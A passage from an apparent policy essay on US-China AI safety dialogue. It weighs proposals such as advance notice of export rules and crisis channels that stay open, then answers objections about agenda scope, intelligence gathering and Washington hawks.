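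At a Brookings event in October 2026, Sheehan said the best near-term result might be something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked there whether arms control was a suitable model and said the short answer was no. He preferred standards and guidelines because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for a treaty.

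Parallel action works only for precautions that a country would want even if its rival did nothing, such as better isolation for the computers used to test AI. It can't produce a slowdown, because a country that slows down alone falls behind.

Advance notice of new rules would prevent surprises such as the Affiliates Rule. It would constrain Washington less than Xiao's advice to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue, since a government that gives notice can still act when it likes. But notice could let buyers stock up before a rule took effect. A confidential warning a day or two ahead would leave little time for that, and it would let Chinese negotiators prepare an answer instead of learning about the rule from the news. It wouldn't make them any happier with the rule itself. China had a few days' public warning in November, when Commerce announced that it was finalising the remote-access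 restrictions, and Beijing still objected.

The last proposal is for channels that stay open during a dispute. China cancelled military talks in 2022 and refused an American call after the balloon incident in 2023, when a conversation might have been most useful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI emergency happens. The two governments could separate the incident channel from the scheduled dialogue and have duty officers exchange test messages every week, so that the line keeps working if a meeting is cancelled. But no agreement can make a government answer, and China refused the 2023 call even though the line was working.

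### Objections

China may refuse an agenda that excludes controls, since it announced an open-ended agenda for Geneva. MOFCOM runs China's export controls, so asking it to leave them out means asking it to ignore much of its job. A complete ban on discussing controls may be unnecessary. Each side could state its complaints for the record at the start and refer them to the trade talks. That would take half an hour and let Chinese officials report at home that they had raised the matter.

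Others worry that the talks would be a cover for gathering intelligence, but some former American officials see the intelligence as a reason to hold them. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that talking was "how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

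The American visit to China's nuclear test site in 1990 supports her argument, which is also useful for persuading sceptics in Washington. But Chinese officials can read it too. If they expect American delegates to look for weaknesses to exploit, they will send people who know little or have orders to say little, and the talks will be less useful for both safety and intelligence. Asia Society similarly notes that the National Security Agency knows a great deal about AI and hacking but, as a spy agency, is an odd choice for the early meetings.

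Hawks in Washington may object that any contact is a concession. They can point to the year when Commerce listed no companies, reportedly for fear of antagonising China. But that restraint followed from diplomacy over trade, not AI. McGuire, who is as hawkish on chips as anyone, sees no contradiction between tighter controls and a narrow dialogue on safety.

Bessent has answered the hawks by presenting the talks as a sign of strength. In May he said the United States could hold them "because we are in the lead", according to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026). That argument may protect the talks from Congress for a time. It also gives Beijing reason to think that Washington might lose interest if China caught up, and Chinese officials who distrust the talks can quote it to argue against them.
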